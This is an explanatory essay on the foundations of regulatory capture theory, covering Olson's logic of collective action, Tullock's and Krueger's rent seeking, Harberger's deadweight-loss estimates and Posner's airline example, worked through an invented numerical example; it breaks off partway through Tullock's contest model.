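# Collective action and rent seeking: the foundations of regulatory capture theory in Olson, Tullock and Krueger

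## The two questions the theory set out to answer

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the industry it covers instead of the public it exists to protect. An example is a licensing board that keeps newcomers out of a trade to benefit those already in it. Capture theory is an attempt to explain why this happens. It usually predicts that an organized industry will beat the general public in a contest over regulation, even when the public has more to lose.

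The best-known version of capture theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is run mainly for the industry's benefit. Many of his colleagues still assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, think "as a rule" is too strong and point out that Stigler's article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture". Political scientists and historians had been describing agencies dominated by the firms they regulated since at least the early 1950s, but their accounts mostly lacked a theory of why this happened.

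Regulatory capture theory drew on the work of economists who were studying other problems. Mancur Olson asked why some groups organize and others do not. Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger asked how much a society loses when people compete for government favours. All three challenged assumptions that other scholars took for granted. Political scientists held that people with a common interest will organize to pursue it, so that pressure groups roughly balance one another. Economists held that money passing from consumers to producers is not a loss to society as a whole. Most economists still thought monopolies and tariffs were a serious problem, but when they excluded these transfers and measured the remaining harm, it was tiny.

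### An invented example

Suppose a good costs 10 dollars to make and sells for 10 dollars. Ten million households each buy 12 units a year, 120 million units in all, and the producers just cover their costs, including an ordinary return on their capital. Then the government introduces a rule that restricts supply. The price rises to 11 dollars, and each household cuts back to 10 units. Five firms of equal size share the market.

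The firms now sell 100 million units a year at a dollar above cost, so they gain 100 million dollars a year, or 20 million each. Economists call this gain a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. The firms were willing to produce at 10 dollars and get 11 only because of the rule.

All of that money comes from the households. Each pays an extra dollar for each of the 10 units it still buys, or 10 dollars per household and 100 million dollars overall. This is a transfer, meaning that one party gains what the other loses.

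Each household also loses value on the 2 units it has stopped buying. Those units cost 10 dollars each to make and were worth between 10 and 11 dollars to the household, say 10.50 on average. The household therefore loses about 50 cents per unit, or a dollar in total, and ten million households lose 10 million dollars. Nobody receives this 10 million dollars. It is the deadweight loss, the value of trades that no longer happen because a restriction raised the price.

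| | Each household | All households | The five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra dollar on 10 units still bought (transfer) | −$10 | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| 2 units no longer bought (deadweight loss) | −$1 | −$10 million | nothing |
| Total | −$11 | −$110 million | +$100 million |

The bottom figure for households is the consumer surplus they lose. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* defines consumer surplus as the most that consumers would be willing to pay minus what they actually pay. On the usual supply-and-demand diagram, the transfer is a rectangle and the deadweight loss is a small triangle beside it, and economists often call them the rectangle and the triangle.

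The households lose 110 million dollars and the firms gain 100 million. The households also outnumber the firms by two million to one, and they have the votes. Why do the firms still prevail?

Stigler put the same puzzle in general terms. When the state grants an industry some power, the industry's benefit will "fall short of the damage to the rest of the community", so one might expect a democracy to reject such requests unless the industry controlled a majority of the votes. His real-world example was the American quota on imported oil, which he estimated raised the cost of petroleum products by 5 billion dollars or more a year. The quota was in force even though he thought it would have lost a direct and informed vote.

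### The belief that pressure groups balance

Many American political scientists would have said that the side facing the larger loss usually wins, given time. The idea goes back to Arthur Bentley's *The Process of Government* (1908), which Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) treated as the founding text of what political scientists called "group theory". Bentley thought that every group has an interest, that every interest shows itself in group action, and that government policy is the result of groups pushing against each other. He rejected the idea that society as a whole has an interest, and thought that anyone who appealed to one was usually speaking for a particular group.

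Bentley also believed that the results were mostly fair, because a group's pressure was more or less in proportion to its numbers. In his example, a few men with heavy wagons are ruining a town's public roads. The mass of taxpayers is "bound to win" in the end and make the wagon owners fit wider tires, even though many of them may not know there is a dispute. He expected a public outcry if special interests got too much out of a legislature. By this reasoning, the ten million households should sooner or later get the five firms' rule repealed.

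Bentley hardly discussed how a scattered majority's interest turns into pressure. David Truman tried to explain this in *The Governmental Process*. He argued that associations form as a society grows more specialized, and that they form faster in hard times. Unemployment and violent swings in prices had "inevitably produced associations" of owners, workers and farmers, who then went to the government for relief. Truman had two reasons for not worrying about the powerful associations. First, people belong to several groups at once, so a manufacturers' association that demanded too high a tariff would annoy its own members, who are also consumers and churchgoers. Second, there were "potential groups" of people who would organize if pushed far enough, and a politician who knows this will take care not to provoke them. On that view, the households in the example hardly need a lobby, because the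 possibility that they could form one protects them.

Some economists held similar views. John R. Commons even called the pressure groups headquartered in Washington more truly representative of the American people than Congress.

Olson had several objections to Truman's theory. If dislocation produces associations, they should have formed fastest during the Industrial Revolution, yet on Truman's own account they had formed fastest in recent years, which were mostly prosperous. Olson granted that British law had banned unions for part of the earlier period. The idea of potential groups was also hard to test, because whenever a group failed to organize, a defender of the theory could reply that the harm must not have been serious. Textbooks gave many examples of what organized lobbies had achieved, but few if any of influence by unorganized groups. Olson quoted a standard text by V. O. Key,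 who wrote that the electrical utilities' lobbyists were "eternally on the job" while lobbyists for their customers were "conspicuous by their absence".

These points are fair, but none is decisive, and a politician who keeps quiet for fear of an outcry leaves little evidence. A logical objection was more damaging. The group theorists assumed that people look after their own economic interests, and concluded that a group of such people will look after the group's interests. This does not follow, because a lobby usually wins a collective good, a benefit that reaches every member of a group once anyone has secured it, including members who did nothing.

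Olson's encyclopedia article *collective action* (2008) describes farmers who would all gain from a tariff on their crop. Each farmer will get the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organization lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone are most unlikely to decide whether it passes. He can keep his money and let the others pay, which economists call free riding, but if all the farmers reason this way, nobody lobbies for the tariff.

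Repealing the rule in the example would be a collective good for ten million households, worth 11 dollars a year to each. Keeping it is also a collective good for five firms, worth 20 million dollars a year to each. Olson argued that small groups can often overcome the temptation to free ride and that large ones usually cannot. If he is right, the two sides are not evenly matched, and the public's greater numbers may even be a disadvantage.

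Olson added in a footnote that even if pressure groups balanced perfectly and every industry got its fair share of favours, the economy would still work less efficiently. He thought every group would end up worse off than if the government had granted none of the requests. The economists took up the question of how large these losses are, which requires measurement.

### Why the measured harm was small

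Mid-century economists measured the harm of a monopoly or a tariff by its deadweight loss alone. They left out the transfer from consumers to producers because one group's loss was the other's gain. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, says they treated transfers as costless redistributions from losers to winners. This method puts the social cost of the rule in the example at 10 million dollars a year and leaves out the 100 million dollar transfer.

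The most famous estimate comes from Arnold Harberger's 1954 paper *Monopoly and Resource Allocation*. He wanted to know how far prices in American manufacturing exceeded costs. Accounts do not show the relevant costs directly, so he worked back from profits. He assumed that the average cost per unit stays about the same however much an industry produces. On that assumption, an industry with an unusually high return on capital was charging too much and producing too little, and one with an unusually low return was doing the opposite. He used average profit rates in 73 manufacturing industries from 1924 to 1928, a period he chose partly because prices had been fairly stable.

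From there the calculation is short. Let *r* be the percentage by which price exceeds cost, *q* the value at cost of what the industry would sell without the markup, and *k* the elasticity of demand, meaning the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Then:

deadweight loss = ½ × *r*² × *q* × *k*

In the invented example, *r* is 10 percent and *q* is 1,200 million dollars. A 10 percent price rise cuts purchases by a sixth, so *k* is about 1.67, and the formula gives 10 million dollars, as before. Squaring the markup keeps the answer small, because 10 percent becomes 1 percent, which the formula then halves.

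Harberger set *k* at 1, which he thought was high. His sample of firms gave a loss of $26.5 million, which he scaled up to $59 million, less than a tenth of 1 percent of national income. Some firms counted patents and goodwill as capital, which made their profit rates look lower than they were. Correcting for this raised the loss to $81 million, just over a tenth of 1 percent. But that figure covered every cause of unequal profits, including ordinary growth and change. Harberger doubted that more than a third of manufacturing profits came from monopoly, so he estimated that monopoly alone caused a loss of no more than a thirteenth of 1 percent of national income, or about $1.40 per person in 1954 dollars.

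The result amazed him, and he had tried at each stage to err on the high side. It also covered less than its later reputation suggests. He measured manufacturing in the 1920s, deferred tariffs and subsidies to another paper, and left the redistribution of income to "my more metaphysically inclined colleagues".

Others got similar numbers. Gordon Tullock's *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) reprints a table that the economist Harvey Leibenstein compiled in 1966. The table includes a second estimate for American monopoly, at 0.01 percent of national product, and several for tariffs, among them 0.05 percent for the European Common Market, 0.18 percent for Germany and at most 1 percent for Britain. Such low estimates were embarrassing for economists, who had spent generations denouncing monopolies and tariffs. Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) quotes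 Robert Mundell's warning that unless economists re-examined their tools, somebody would conclude that economics "has ceased to be important". Some graduate students Tullock had talked to were already deciding that tariffs and monopolies did not much matter.

Leibenstein's solution was to suppose that firms protected from competition grow slack and let their costs rise. Tullock instead proposed that firms spend real resources to get that protection, so part of the rectangle is also a loss to society.

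The estimate that the triangle is small has not held up well. Baqaee and Farhi (2020), in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, used the markups of individual American firms to estimate that removing the resulting misallocation would raise productivity by about 15 percent, more than a hundred times Harberger's figure. They caution against relying on the exact number, because the data are imperfect and they had to fill in many gaps. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (2026) puts the loss in Chile's three largest manufacturing industries in 1996 at 3 to 6 percent of their revenue, and cites a 2023 estimate by Edmond and colleagues that markups cost around 7.5 percent of consumption.

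These newer figures count markups from every source, so they do not measure the cost of captured regulation. They do suggest that the puzzle of the 1960s arose partly from how economists had measured deadweight loss. Tullock's argument still holds because it concerns the 100 million dollars that the old method left out, and that sum exists regardless of the size of the deadweight loss triangle.

### The order of publication

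Olson's book came out in 1965 and Tullock's paper in 1967. Tullock later said that the *American Economic Review* and the *Southern Economic Journal* had rejected the paper as wrong. The *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it because its ideas were already well known, in a letter signed by George Stigler. The *Western Economic Journal*, then new and obscure, published it, and as far as Tullock knew, nobody responded.

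Stigler's 1971 article took from Olson the point that a compact group of producers will organize better than its customers. ProMarket (2021), a magazine published at the University of Chicago, traces the birth of capture theory to that step. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which Krueger published in the *American Economic Review* in 1974, examined the competition for import licences in India and Turkey. Tullock considered its theory essentially the same as his and assumed that she had never seen his paper. Krueger coined the term "rent seeking", which means spending real resources to obtain or keep a rent without adding to what society produces.

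## Why small groups organize and large ones do not

Many people had noticed free riding before 1965, but Olson made the stronger claim that nobody in a large group will voluntarily contribute to a collective good, even if every member wants it and they all agree on how to get it. A small group may do better, because a single member can gain enough to make contributing worthwhile.

### The argument

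Olson assumed that people are rational, by which he meant only that they pursue their goals, selfish or not, by effective means. He also assumed a group so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Each member is then in the same position as the farmers who want a tariff, so no one contributes.

One objection to Olson's argument is that a member will keep paying because he fears that others will stop if he does. Olson answered by comparing the group to a competitive industry. The firms would earn more if they all produced less, because the price would rise. But each firm is too small to affect the price on its own, so each produces as much as it profitably can and the price falls. No firm holds back for fear that the others will raise their output too, since they would not notice what it did. Likewise, one lost subscription in a large association does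 not noticeably raise anyone else's bill.

Olson also did not expect loyalty to make up for the weak incentive to contribute in large groups. Citizens are often patriotic and all benefit from law and order, yet no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions.

The argument is weaker for people who care about others. Olson thought that even a selfless farmer would not cut his output to raise the price for other farmers, because none of them would notice the benefit. He compared such a farmer to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. But tiny benefits can add up to a large total. Suppose that a campaign to repeal the rule in the invented example costs 5 million dollars a year, and that each dollar buys an equal chance of success. Each dollar is then worth 22 dollars to the ten million households together, though only about two millionths of a dollar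 to each. Someone who counted everybody's gain would give the dollar. The argument therefore holds only if people are mostly self-interested or ignore benefits spread too thinly to notice.

### The formula

Let *Vg* be the value of the collective good to the whole group, *Vi* its value to one member, and *C* its cost. The member's share of the group's gain is *F* = *Vi*/*Vg*. A member comes out ahead by paying for everything alone if *Vi* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *Vg* gives Olson's condition:

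*F* > *C*/*Vg*

In the invented example, a campaign for or against the rule costs 5 million dollars a year. The table also shows what would happen if 1,000 equal firms shared the market instead of five.

| | Group's gain (*Vg*) | Cost over group's gain (*C*/*Vg*) | One member's share (*F*) | One member's gain (*Vi*) | Would a member pay alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms | $100 million | 5% | 20% | $20 million | Yes |
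| 1,000 firms | $100 million | 5% | 0.1% | $100,000 | No |
| Ten million households | $110 million | about 4.5% | 0.00001% | $11 | No |

Suppose 1,000 equal firms would together gain 100 million dollars from a campaign that costs 5 million. Each firm would gain only 100,000 dollars, so none would pay for the campaign alone. Paying alone would be profitable only if the industry had 19 or fewer equal firms. But if one of the 1,000 firms made a tenth of the industry's sales and received a tenth of the gain, it would gain 10 million dollars and could fund the campaign by itself.

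*Vg* appears on both sides of the condition and cancels out, so the lone payer only needs his own gain to exceed the cost. Olson knew this and explained in a footnote that he kept the group's gain in the formula to study the effect of group size. In the example, adding firms makes lone action less likely only because more firms split the same 100 million dollars.

### Too little, and unevenly paid for

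Even a group that gets its collective good will usually get too little of it. The group does best by buying more until the last unit adds as much to the cost as to the group's gain, or *dVg/dT* = *dC/dT*, where *T* is the amount of the good, *Vg* is the group's gain and *C* is the cost. A member acting alone counts only his own share of the gain, *F*, so he stops when *F* × *dVg/dT* = *dC/dT*. One of the five firms, with a fifth of the market, will stop once another dollar of lobbying brings the industry less than 5 dollars.

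Suppose spending another 2 million dollars would make the rule stricter and earn the five firms another 8 million dollars together. A firm that paid for this alone would get back only 1.6 million, a net loss of 400,000, so none of them does it. If they split the extra cost in the same proportions as the extra gain, each would pay 400,000 dollars and receive 1.6 million. Olson showed that, when participation is voluntary, no other way of sharing costs gets the group to the best amount.

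If one firm instead has 60 percent of the market and the other four have 10 percent each, the big firm would get 4.8 million of the extra 8 million dollars, so it pays the 2 million itself. The small firms would get only 800,000 each, so they leave it to the big one. The group comes closer to the amount of the collective good that suits it best, but the big firm pays the whole cost and gets 60 percent of the benefit.

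Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and added that he meant no moral judgement by the word. He thought the same tendency might explain why large countries pay more than their share towards NATO and the United Nations. He pointed out that the simple model exaggerates this tendency, because a member who has already spent heavily will value his remaining money more.

### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

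The five firms are what Olson called a privileged group, one in which at least one member gains enough from the collective good to pay its whole cost alone. Such a group will probably get the good, and may not need an organization. It can still fail for a time if each firm waits for another to act.

In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but the group is small enough for each to notice what the others do. Thirty equal firms would gain about 3.3 million dollars each, less than the campaign costs. If they split the bill equally and one dropped out, each of the others would owe almost 6,000 dollars more. They might then stop paying too, which gives the first firm a reason to stay in. Olson thought that such a group might succeed or fail, and that nobody could predict which from theory.

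With 1,000 firms, a dropout would add only about 5 dollars to each of the other bills, so nobody would react. These firms are a latent group, as are the ten million households. A latent group is also harder to organize because there are more members to find and negotiate with. Social pressure is less effective too, since most of the members will never meet. Friends can shame each other into contributing, but Olson thought a large group could use such pressure only if it was a federation of small ones.

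### How large groups organize anyway

American unions, farmers and doctors all had large lobbies when Olson was writing, which looks like a problem for his theory. He argued that people had joined because of selective incentives rather than to support the lobbying. A selective incentive is a reward that only contributors receive or a penalty that only non-contributors face. It works only if it is worth more to a member than his share of the cost of the collective good.

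An organization that only lobbies can offer people no separate incentive to join, because it cannot legally force them to and has nothing to sell them. But a union can make membership a condition of employment, and a professional society can sell insurance to its members. Once people have joined for those reasons, the organization can spend part of its income on lobbying. Olson called this the by-product theory of large pressure groups.

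The theory has to explain why a competitor does not offer the same service without charging extra for lobbying. Olson conceded that an organization in a perfectly competitive market, with no special advantage, would have no money to spare for politics. To fund lobbying, an organization needs some market power or a benefit that its political work helps it obtain, such as lower taxes.

The American Medical Association had several such advantages. Local medical societies helped members who were sued for malpractice, including by providing colleagues who would testify on their behalf. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership, and with it his insurance and access to these witnesses. The association also ran educational conventions and published journals. In a Michigan survey, 89 percent of doctors received its main journal, while fewer than 30 percent read any medical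 literature other than that journal and the state society's.

Olson contrasted the doctors with college professors, who got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies. The professors' political association had only 66,645 members at the start of 1965 and far less influence than the doctors had.

The American Farm Bureau Federation makes a better test because its services changed over time. Under a 1914 law, the federal government shared the cost of county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would pay for an agent only where farmers had formed an association. These associations became the county Farm Bureaus, and in 1919 their state organizations set up the national federation. Members got the agent's help first, so their dues bought them an advantage over other farmers.

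The American Farm Bureau Federation's membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though its political work grew and it helped to pass laws popular with farmers. If farmers had been joining for the lobbying, membership should have risen. Olson blamed the fall on an agreement that restricted what county agents could do for the Farm Bureau, which made it easier for non-members to get the agents' help. Membership recovered after 1933, when the agents began to administer the New Deal's farm subsidies.

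Hard times on the farms could also explain some of the decline, but they do not easily explain why membership diverged in two neighbouring states. In 1925 the Illinois Farm Bureau had a tenth fewer members than Iowa's, but by 1933 it had twice as many. Illinois had built up cooperative businesses and insurance companies that generally reserved their dividends or policies for members. Other states copied the system, and national membership reached 1,275,000 in 1947.

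Olson also discussed the National Farmers Organization, which was trying to raise prices by getting farmers to withhold their crops, without offering them selective incentives. It had not yet succeeded, and he wrote that lasting success without violence or other selective incentives would tend to refute his theory.

Some groups can find selective incentives more easily than others. The unemployed, for example, cannot make membership a condition of having a job. Olson later observed that doctors and lawyers usually organize before workers form unions, and that skilled workers form unions before unskilled workers do. He concluded that collective action tends to favour people who are already well off.

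### What the business lobbies show

Olson thought business needed less of this help because most industries contain only a few firms. An official index of lobbies registered in the late 1940s listed 1,247 organizations, excluding Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. Most trade associations were small. Of 421 in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and the median membership was between 24 and 50. In almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50 percent of the costs, which fits the "exploitation" argument.

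The rest of this evidence is harder to interpret. A list of registered lobbies leaves out the industries that tried to organize and failed. Many trade associations also collected debts, checked customers' credit and supplied statistics, so firms may have joined for these selective incentives as much as because their group was small. An association with 30 members is probably an intermediate group, for which the theory makes no firm prediction. Olson argued that business as a whole had no special power, since it is a large group and as hard to organize as any other.

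Olson's theory is mainly about how many people are in a group. People often sum it up as "concentrated benefits and diffuse costs", which shifts the emphasis to how much each person has at stake. That phrase does not appear in the chapters where Olson sets out his theory of groups, or in the one where he applies it to lobbies.

### Is it the number of members or the size of the stake?

In the invented example, each household has 11 dollars at stake, however many households there are. That is too little for any household to fund a 5-million-dollar campaign alone. The firms, by contrast, divide a fixed rent, so each new firm leaves less for the others.

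The political scientist John Chamberlin worked out the consequences in a 1974 article, "Provision of Public Goods as a Function of Group Size". If a newcomer contributes to a good that everyone can enjoy in full, the existing members can cut back. They usually spend only part of the saving on themselves, so the larger group ends up with more of the good even though each member gives less. When members have to divide the good between them, as the firms do, the total can fall, as Olson expected. Olson's point about underprovision holds in both cases, because the ideal amount grows faster than the actual one.

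Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, also argued that larger groups act less often when the cost of the good rises with the number of people who share it. If the cost hardly changes, they argued, larger groups should act more often, because they have more resources and are more likely to include a few people with both strong interest and the means to act. Repealing a rule costs about the same however many people benefit, so the households' numbers should help them, since ten million households may include some wealthy campaigners. Olson had allowed for a large group in which one member would pay alone, but he dismissed the case as "empirically trivial".

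Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups competing for the same prize and found that the effect of group size depends on how fast the cost of lobbying rises with a member's effort. If a 1 percent increase in effort raises the cost by 2 percent or more, larger groups are more effective even when members have to divide the prize. If the cost rises by less than 2 percent, larger groups are still more effective provided that enough of the prize is a public good, which every member can enjoy in full. The share that must be a public good falls towards zero as the rise in cost approaches 2 percent.

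This works because lobbying can cost less in total when many people each do a little than when a few do a lot. Suppose the cost of lobbying rises with the cube of each member's effort. Doubling the membership halves each member's share of a divided prize, which cuts each one's effort by about 29 percent, but total effort still rises by about 41 percent. The assumption is more plausible for time than for money, since the thousandth dollar of a donation costs the same as the first. The argument also requires the first bit of effort to be almost no trouble. For a household with 11 dollars at stake, finding out about the rule and writing a letter may already be too much.

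Economists have usually tested the effect of group size in the laboratory with a game in which each player divides tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account pays its owner, say, one cent. A token in the group account pays every player a fixed fraction of a cent, whoever put it there. If that fraction is 0.3, a player who contributes a token gives up one cent and gets back 0.3 of a cent, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But the token pays a group of 4 a total of 1.2 cents, and a group of 100 a total of 30 cents.

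In a public goods game, an experimenter can change the number of players without changing what each gets back from a contribution. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when the individual return also fell, but not when only the number of players rose.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, compared groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. They varied the individual return from 0.04 to 0.75, according to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*. With a return of 0.3, the groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best possible result than the groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 0.75, size made no significant difference. One reason the larger groups did better at 0.3 may be that a token does far more good in a large group at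 the same individual return, so generous players have more reason to give.

*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* (2018) reports experiments closer to the situation Olson had in mind. In groups of up to 100, each contribution had an almost negligible effect, yet large groups still provided the good much as small ones did.

These experiments apply better to the 1,000 firms than to the households. If each dollar again buys an equal chance of success, a dollar of lobbying returns 2 cents to one of the firms, not far below the lowest return Isaac and colleagues tried. Olson's prediction that such firms would contribute nothing therefore seems too strong, if managers behave like the players. A household's return is about 9,000 times smaller than a firm's, so results from groups of 100 are little evidence of what households would do.

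Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage forests, fisheries and irrigation, rejected what she called the "zero contribution thesis". She argued that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect enough others to do the same. This would explain why players in the experiments often start by giving about half their tokens, then give less in later rounds as they discover that others are free riding.

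A defender of Olson can reply that conditional cooperators need to know what other people are doing, which is much easier in a village than among ten million households. Communities that sustain cooperation also tend to watch their members and punish free riders, and punishments are selective incentives. Olson even counted guilt as one, because it affects only those who fail to contribute. Counting guilt stretches the idea too far, since almost any voluntary contribution would then fit the theory. Olson saw this problem and refused to use moral motives to explain any of his cases, arguing that nobody could verify them. But without moral motives, he has no good explanation for why players give tokens away when nobody can reward or punish them.

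Field evidence does not show a simple effect of size either. *Group Size and Collective Action* compares 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that monitor their community forests. The medium-sized villages did much better than the small or large ones. Fixed costs may be part of the reason, because a forest guard's wage is a heavier burden for a village with few households. Olson listed start-up costs among the reasons large groups fail, but a group can also fail because it is too small to cover them.

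## What competition for government favours costs

Harberger's method leaves out the 100 million dollars a year that pass from the households to the firms in the invented example. Tullock agreed that the transfer itself costs society nothing, but he argued in 1967 that people will use up real resources trying to win that money or to stop someone else from winning it.

Tullock compared this to theft. A thief who takes 100 dollars gains what the victim loses, so by the old reasoning theft does no harm to society as a whole. But the thief has used time and tools that he could have put to useful work, and householders buy locks to keep thieves out. Those resources are lost whether or not the burglary succeeds. Tullock recalled that the *American Economic Review*'s referee advised him to remove the part about theft before trying another journal.

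Lobbying works the same way. A firm hires lawyers to obtain a favourable rule, its opponents hire lawyers to block it, and all those lawyers could have been doing other work. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, applied the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. He thought that people will invest in getting or avoiding a transfer wherever one is likely.

Tullock later gave the example of a firm that makes almost no profit because it has competitors, but would make 100 dollars without them. If it can force them out for 99 dollars, it will, and its books will then show a profit of 1 dollar. This would explain why Harberger found so little monopoly. He inferred monopoly from profits, and a firm that has spent most of its monopoly profit on getting the monopoly looks much like any other firm.

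Dissipation is economists' term for the share of a rent that people use up in competing for it. Tullock assumed 99 percent in his illustration. If the firm could instead get rid of its competitors for 5 dollars, it would keep the other 95. Whether dissipation is usually high or low therefore matters a great deal, and Krueger gave a reason to expect it to be complete.

### Krueger's import licences

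When a government limits imports of a good, the good sells for more at home than it costs abroad, so a licence to import it becomes valuable. Krueger described several ways governments handed out these licences. Some gave them to manufacturers in proportion to the size of their factories, so a firm might build a new plant while its old one stood partly idle, to get more licences. Others divided them among all the wholesalers who applied. Too many wholesalers then went into business, each too small to be efficient and earning only an ordinary return. Where officials decided case by case, businessmen travelled to the capital, moved their firms there, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes.

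Her model reduces this to a country that grows food and exports some of it in exchange for consumer goods. People work either on farms or in distributing the imports, and under free trade both jobs pay the same. A quota raises the price of imports, so distributors now earn more than farm workers. If nobody else could become a distributor, the quota would do the same harm as a tariff that let in the same quantity, and the only difference would be who got the money. But people can leave the farms and compete for licences. Krueger assumed that they keep doing so until the average income of everyone in the import trade, with or without a licence, falls to the farm wage:

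*w* = *pM* / (*D* + *S*)

Here *w* is the farm wage, *p* is the distributors' margin on each unit imported, *M* is the number of units, *D* is the number of workers it takes to distribute them and *S* is the number of surplus workers competing for licences. Rearranging gives *pM* = *wD* + *wS*. Distribution really costs only *wD*, so the rest of the margin is rent:

rent = *pM* − *wD* = *wS*

The rent therefore equals the wages that the surplus workers could have earned on farms. Suppose the farm wage is 1,000 dollars a year, 1,000 workers can handle all the imports, and the margins add up to 3 million dollars. People will enter the trade until it has 3,000 workers. The rent is 2 million dollars, which is what the 2,000 surplus workers would have earned by farming. Krueger noted that the rent somewhat overstates the loss if each additional farm worker adds less food than the one before.

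Some familiar advice about trade policy no longer holds in this model. Economists usually thought that a restriction did less harm when people went on buying nearly as much at the higher price, because the triangle was then small. When people compete for licences, these cases do the most harm, because the rent is large. Banning an import can be better than a quota, since there are no licences to compete for. Giving every licence to one importer will generally make the country richer than letting people compete for them, although the government then openly favours that importer.

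Krueger estimated that rents in India in 1964 were worth 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences made up 10.3 billion of this. She cautiously valued the licences at 75 percent of the value of the imports, although an official committee had put their worth at 100 to 500 percent of their face value.

For Turkey, Krueger had prices for a sample of about a tenth of imports in 1968. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and other charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup for their normal costs leaves 1,404 million lira in rents, more than two and a half times what the goods cost on arrival. Imports were 6 percent of national income, so if the sample was typical, rents came to about 15 percent of gross national product.

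These are estimates of what the licences were worth. David Henderson, the editor of Econlib's encyclopedia, points out that Krueger did not try to estimate how much of the rents people used up in competing for them. Her figures measure waste only if people used up all of the rents. She thought it would be surprising if nobody competed for prizes that large, which is reasonable, but it is only a reason to think that people used up some of the rents.

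Exemptions from American tariffs are a modern counterpart to these licences. A firm that gets one can import more cheaply than its competitors, and the exemption is worth the duty it saves. American tariffs rose sharply in 2025, and Bloomberg Government found that lobbying filings on trade were up 42 percent from the year before. Some of those lobbyists were presumably arguing about the tariffs themselves, and the number of filings does not measure spending on seeking exemptions.

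### Posner and the airlines

In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), a draft of an article published the next year, the legal scholar Richard Posner tried to estimate the losses in the United States. He assumed that anyone can compete for a monopoly, so firms keep spending until they expect no profit from the attempt. He also assumed that this competition does not raise the price of what the firms buy, such as lawyers' time. If it did, part of the spending would go on higher fees, which are a transfer to the lawyers.

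On these assumptions, the whole rent is lost. If ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth 1 million dollars, each will spend 100,000 dollars trying to get it. The winner makes a large profit, and the nine losers account for most of the cost. Posner thought economists had overlooked this cost because a failed lobbying campaign creates no monopoly for them to study.

Posner's main example was the airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board, their regulator, raised fares by 66 percent, according to the average of the estimates he found. The airlines could not cut fares to attract passengers, so they competed by offering better service until the extra cost used up the profit. Their accounts showed only ordinary returns. Posner admitted that this spending was not all wasted, because passengers got some benefit from the better service, though not enough that they would have chosen to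 pay for it.

He put the total cost to society at 20 percent of the airlines' revenue, but his own reasoning implies about 60 percent. If fares are 66 percent above cost, about 40 cents of every dollar in fares is overcharge, all of which he counted as lost. He calculated that the deadweight loss was half as large, which adds about 20 cents. He seems to have subtracted the deadweight loss instead of adding it. The draft's figures for milk, oil, trucking and eyeglasses contain the same mistake, so its estimate for regulation as a whole, perhaps 2 percent of national product, is also too low. All these figures depend on full dissipation, and 60 percent is an upper limit for the airlines because it leaves out the value of the better service.

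### What counts as waste

Bribery can waste resources even though the bribe itself only transfers money from the importer to the official. Krueger and Posner both argued that people will compete for the jobs in which they can collect bribes. If those jobs require a degree, more people will study for one than the economy needs, and some will stay unemployed while they try to get one of the jobs.

That reply works only if the jobs are open to competition. When a minister gives them to his cousins, most of the bribe money may remain a transfer, which would make the cost to society much lower than the rent. Posner himself relied on the difference between payments and real costs when he discussed television licences. The government awarded the licences to whichever applicant made the best case at a hearing, so applicants spent heavily on hearings. If the government auctioned them, the winner's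 money would go to the public. Applicants might still spend something on rigging the auction, which Posner wanted the law to punish.

A second objection is that nobody can call lobbying wasteful without first judging the policy. Suppose a consumer group spends a million dollars campaigning against the rule in the invented example. Tullock would count the million as a cost of the fight over the transfer, but if the group wins, it ends a deadweight loss of 10 million dollars a year. Posner accepted a similar point about patents, which exist because the hope of a monopoly draws money into invention.

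Tullock remarked that economists seldom use the term "rent seeking" for efforts to redistribute income, even though the elderly in America had organized to press for large transfers. He suspected that this was because most economists approve of such transfers. If so, economists often use the term to express disapproval of a policy as well as to describe what people spend trying to obtain it.

The objection is weaker against Krueger's model than against the wider use of the term. She compared a quota and a tariff that let in the same amount of imports, and showed that the country has more food under the tariff because fewer people are competing for licences. Someone who favours restricting imports can still accept that result. Lobbying is harder to judge because lobbyists sometimes give legislators information they need, while the surplus importers in Krueger's model contribute nothing.

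### How much of the prize rivals spend

Tullock came to doubt that dissipation is always complete. In *Efficient Rent Seeking*, first published in 1980, Tullock (2008) pointed out that the average and marginal cost of seeking a rent may differ. If the first dollar a firm spends improves its chances more than the last, the firm will stop when the last dollar just pays for itself, and will still have gained on the earlier ones.

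He studied this with a simple contest. Suppose the government in the invented example is going to give the whole restricted market, worth 100 million dollars, to a single firm, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of everything the firms spend. Let *V* be the prize, *x* one firm's spending and *y* the spending of all its rivals. The firm expects to make

*V* × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

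and it will stop spending when one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings:

*V* × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1

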